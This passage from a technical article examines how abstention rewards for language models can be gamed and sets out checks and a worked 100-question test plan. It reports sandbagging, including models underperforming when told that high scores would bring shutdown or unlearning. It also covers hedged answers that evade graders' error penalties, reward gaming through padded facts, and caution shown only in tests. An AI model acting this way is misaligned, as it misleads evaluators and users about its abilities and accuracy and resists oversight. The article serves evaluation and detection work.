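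Developers can look for abstentions that follow very little reasoning, mostly on questions that need many steps. They can then rerun those questions and require the model to work through them before it decides whether to answer. Just asking for more effort may not be enough. When a prompt described the task as very important and asked for detailed reasoning, the original models added 293 tokens on unanswerable questions, but the models trained with the length penalty added only 103.

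The same paper proposes a different reward that penalizes only the share of reasoning that comes after the model first notes that information is missing. A model could game this reward by noting this later without shortening its reasoning. The researchers therefore tracked where the first mention occurred and found that it stayed in about the same place or moved earlier.

### Hiding ability

Deliberately underperforming on an evaluation is called sandbagging. A model might do this if a high score would lead to retraining or tighter restrictions. Answering "I don't know" would be a convenient way to sandbag, since it looks honest and loses no points under the net score.

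There is evidence that models sandbag, but it doesn't establish that they falsely claim ignorance to hide what they know. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which leading models underperformed after a prompt led them to believe that high ability would result in unlearning or shutdown. Its own experiments suggest that context can cause this without any training in deception.

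Some sandbagging tests would miss that behaviour. *Propensities Please* (2026) gives models data-analysis questions as ordinary work requests, then repeats the ones they got right, labelled as a dangerous-capability evaluation. A question counts as sandbagged if the model submits a wrong answer the second time and a language model judges the error deliberate. The count excludes runs with no submitted answer, so it would miss a model that withheld its answers. Reporting how often models fail to submit an answer under each condition would fix this.

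Another test looks for scores below chance. On four-option questions, a model that knows nothing should get about 25% right. A model that gets 10 or fewer right out of 100 is probably avoiding answers it knows, because random guessing scores that low only about once in 7,000 attempts. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrowed this idea from tests for faked memory loss and similar symptoms in people. The test didn't work on small models, which responded to instructions to underperform by favouring certain answer positions. If the correct answers are spread evenly, always choosing C scores 25%, the same as a model that knows nothing. Llama-3-8B also favoured certain positions, according to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). Shuffling the options exposes this habit but doesn't show whether the model knew the answers.

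Asking a model directly whether it is sandbagging is unreliable too. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to models that had not been trained to sandbag. Llama-3.1-8B falsely confessed on six questions and Llama-3.3-70B on three, while three other models made no false confessions.

A model's internal activity may give better evidence. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models on logic problems and rewarded them for making an unproved claim. After a model had learned to make the claim when it was false, a simple classifier could still identify the correct verdict from the model's internal activity. But that task had only two possible verdicts, and detecting whether a model has learned a particular birthday could be much harder.

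A reward that depends on the model's own success rate could also create an incentive to fail. Under *TIAR*, the reward for abstaining rises as the model's attempts fail more often, so a model could increase it by failing on purpose. This is less likely because training would still penalize the failed attempts. Estimating the success rate from an earlier saved version of the model would prevent this.

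### Hedging around the grader

Suppose a grader marks "I'm not certain, but it may be 1912" as correct when the year is right and as an abstention when it is wrong. A model with probability *p* of being right then averages *p* points by hedging, whatever the error penalty, so every guess is worthwhile. If the grader marks only half of the hedged wrong answers as abstentions, a penalty of 3 acts like one of 1.5, and the confidence needed to justify guessing falls from 75% to 60%.

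Graders can prevent this by treating hedged answers the same way whether they are right or wrong. The grader in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* ignores hedges and counts even a random guess as an attempt. AA-Omniscience's grader counts a guess after "I don't know" as an abstention. Haas and colleagues' grader judges the answer a response commits to, and counts a list of guesses as an abstention if the response doesn't choose one.

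Questions with numerical answers can still leave a loophole. The instructions by Haas and colleagues include a question about a paper's citation count, for which any figure from 118,000 to 122,000 is correct. "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted. If the grader accepts "around 120k" as correct, a model can add "around" to every number and avoid the error penalty without losing credit for correct answers.

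Automatic graders also apply their rules inconsistently. Haas and colleagues had an earlier grader mark each response ten times and found that hedges and soft refusals were among the recurring causes of disagreement. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a person and a model judge disagreed on 16 of 100 responses to unanswerable questions. In ten of these, the judge labeled the response an abstention and the person did not. One judge tried for *AbstentionBench* erred in the other direction, missing a quarter of the abstentions that people had identified.

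*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) suggests how much such errors could matter. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and about 44% of all attempts were wrong. If a grader counted every hedged wrong answer as an abstention and every hedged right answer as correct, the net score on those attempts would double from about 11 to 22, even though the responses were the same.

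These weaknesses in graders are well documented, but the claim that abstention rewards will teach models to exploit them is only a prediction. The models in *Wrong with Confidence* left three quarters of their errors unhedged, which doesn't suggest that they had learned hedging as a strategy. A rapid rise in hedging during training, without a change in the accuracy of the underlying answers, would be a warning sign.

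*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that a model gamed a factuality reward in a related way, by including true facts that were less relevant to the question. Its responses won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's. Adding a reward for relevance raised this to 54.4%, and the share of its claims that were true was still 23.1 percentage points higher than the original model's.

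### Caution only in tests

A developer might penalise errors on questions that state a rubric, but train the model on all other questions with a preference reward that favours confident answers. When unsure, the model would then earn the most reward by abstaining if the question states a rubric and guessing if it doesn't. Its results would improve on tests that state a rubric, but users who don't include one in their questions would still get guesses.

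Kalai and colleagues showed in a SimpleQA experiment that models respond to stated rubrics. Adjusting to a penalty stated in the question isn't gaming in itself. An abstention reward might teach models to be cautious only when tested, but this is still a prediction.

Models can also fail to adjust to the rubric. *Honesty over Accuracy* tested 11 leading models on mathematics, medicine and science questions with stated penalties from 1 to 100. They typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time. With a penalty of 25, a model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong averages −1.6 points per question, while always abstaining would score zero. The researchers also trained a single model to follow the penalty stated in the prompt (0, 1, 2, 5 or 10). It abstained more as the penalty rose, but the effect was weak, and separate models trained for each penalty did better.

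A model that is cautious only when it sees a test's instructions would do equally well on public and private questions, so keeping some questions private doesn't detect this behavior. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Artificial Analysis found that 86 models' net scores on the two sets were almost perfectly correlated (*r* = 0.991). This suggests that the models haven't simply memorized the public questions, but it doesn't show whether they are as cautious outside the test.

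A better check is to put the same questions in ordinary requests, without a rubric or any mention of a test. If selective risk is much higher in that run, the model's caution depends on the test format.

### A test plan

The plan works best if the designer sets aside the questions and rubrics before training begins and runs every check on both the starting model and the trained one.

1. Force an answer to each question the model declined, several times. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, did this 256 times per question and used a conservative estimate of the success rate to decide which questions the model could answer. The comparison with the starting model matters because merely offering the option to abstain can reduce coverage. Before training, their 7-billion-parameter model answered 91% of its answerable questions without the option and 51% with it.
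2. Match answerable and unanswerable questions. Removing one necessary number from a mathematics problem creates an unanswerable twin. As in *AgentAbstain*, give credit only when the model handles both versions correctly.
3. Test several penalties, including some that training never used. A model trained with penalties of 1 and 3 could face 2 and 9 as well. Coverage should fall as the penalty rises, and the score should not fall below zero. One penalty can give a misleading picture. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, a model trained without a penalty averaged 0.84 points when errors were free and −2.36 when they cost 20.
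4. Draw a risk-coverage curve. Rank the forced answers by confidence, for example by how often repeated attempts agree, and calculate selective risk at each level of coverage. If the trained model makes as many errors as the starting model at the same coverage, training has only made it answer less often. It hasn't improved its ability to tell which answers are reliable.
5. Rephrase the rubric. The model should make the same choices whether the question states a penalty of 3 or the equivalent credit of 0.75 for abstaining. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) compares three styles of instruction on questions whose correct option is missing. A correct answer would earn 4 points and a wrong one loses 0.5, 1 or 2, which gives thresholds of only 11%, 20% and 33%. A model that doesn't notice the missing option may therefore be following the rubric when it guesses, so larger penalties would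 make a clearer test.
6. Audit the grader. Give it plain and hedged versions of the same right and wrong answers. Then have people read a random sample of the responses it labelled as abstentions, along with any whose grade changes when the grader marks them again.

The forced answers need careful interpretation, because a single abstention can be partly due to chance. *Honesty over Accuracy* reports that a model's accuracy on logic puzzles rose from 77.5% to 92.5% when it was asked the same puzzles again after abstaining.

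### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a developer wants a legal assistant to answer only when it is at least 75% sure, and tests it on 100 answerable questions with a stated penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer.

| Run | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric stated, original grades | 36 | 4 | 60 | 24 |
| Same responses after the grader audit | 36 | 16 | 48 | −12 |
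| Answers forced on the 48 abstentions | 66 | 34 | 0 | −36 |
| Ordinary requests, no rubric | 62 | 33 | 5 | −37 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The original grades give a hallucination rate of about 6% (4/64). The audit finds that 12 of the 60 supposed abstentions contain a specific wrong answer alongside a disclaimer. Counting these as wrong raises the hallucination rate to 25% (16/64) and puts the assistant below a model that always abstains.

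In the forced run, the assistant gets 30 of the remaining 48 questions right. This 63% average is below the 75% threshold, which suggests that abstaining was better than answering them all, but the assistant should have answered some of them. When the developer asks each question ten times, the assistant is nearly always right on 20 of them. On a fresh attempt, it gets 19 of these right and one wrong, so answering them would have added 16 points. On the other 28, it gets 11 right and 17 wrong, so answering them would have lost 40 points.

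The developer can then look for the reason. If the assistant answers most of the 20 questions when it is made to reason for longer, the length penalty is a likely cause. If it declines them only when the prompt mentions an evaluation, it may be hiding ability. The assistant also has a separate problem with ordinary requests, where it gives 33 wrong answers, about twice as many as in the audited test.

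Pairing each answerable question with a matched unanswerable one would show whether the assistant can recognise a missing fact. Even if it declined 95 of the 100 unanswerable questions, at most 52 of the 100 pairs could earn credit, because it also declined 48 of the answerable questions.

### What the checks can miss

Forcing a model to answer reveals hidden knowledge only if the model then gives its best answer. If it chooses at random, both in tests and in ordinary requests, its record looks the same as that of a model that doesn't know the answers. *Below-Chance Blindness* cites work that recovered hidden ability by adding noise to a model, but this method requires access to the model itself, and failing to recover any ability doesn't prove that none was hidden.

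The ordinary-request run has a similar weakness, because a model might still recognise it as a test. Checking a sample of real conversations would avoid this, but someone would have to research the answer to each question, and for many abstentions it would remain unclear whether the model could have answered.
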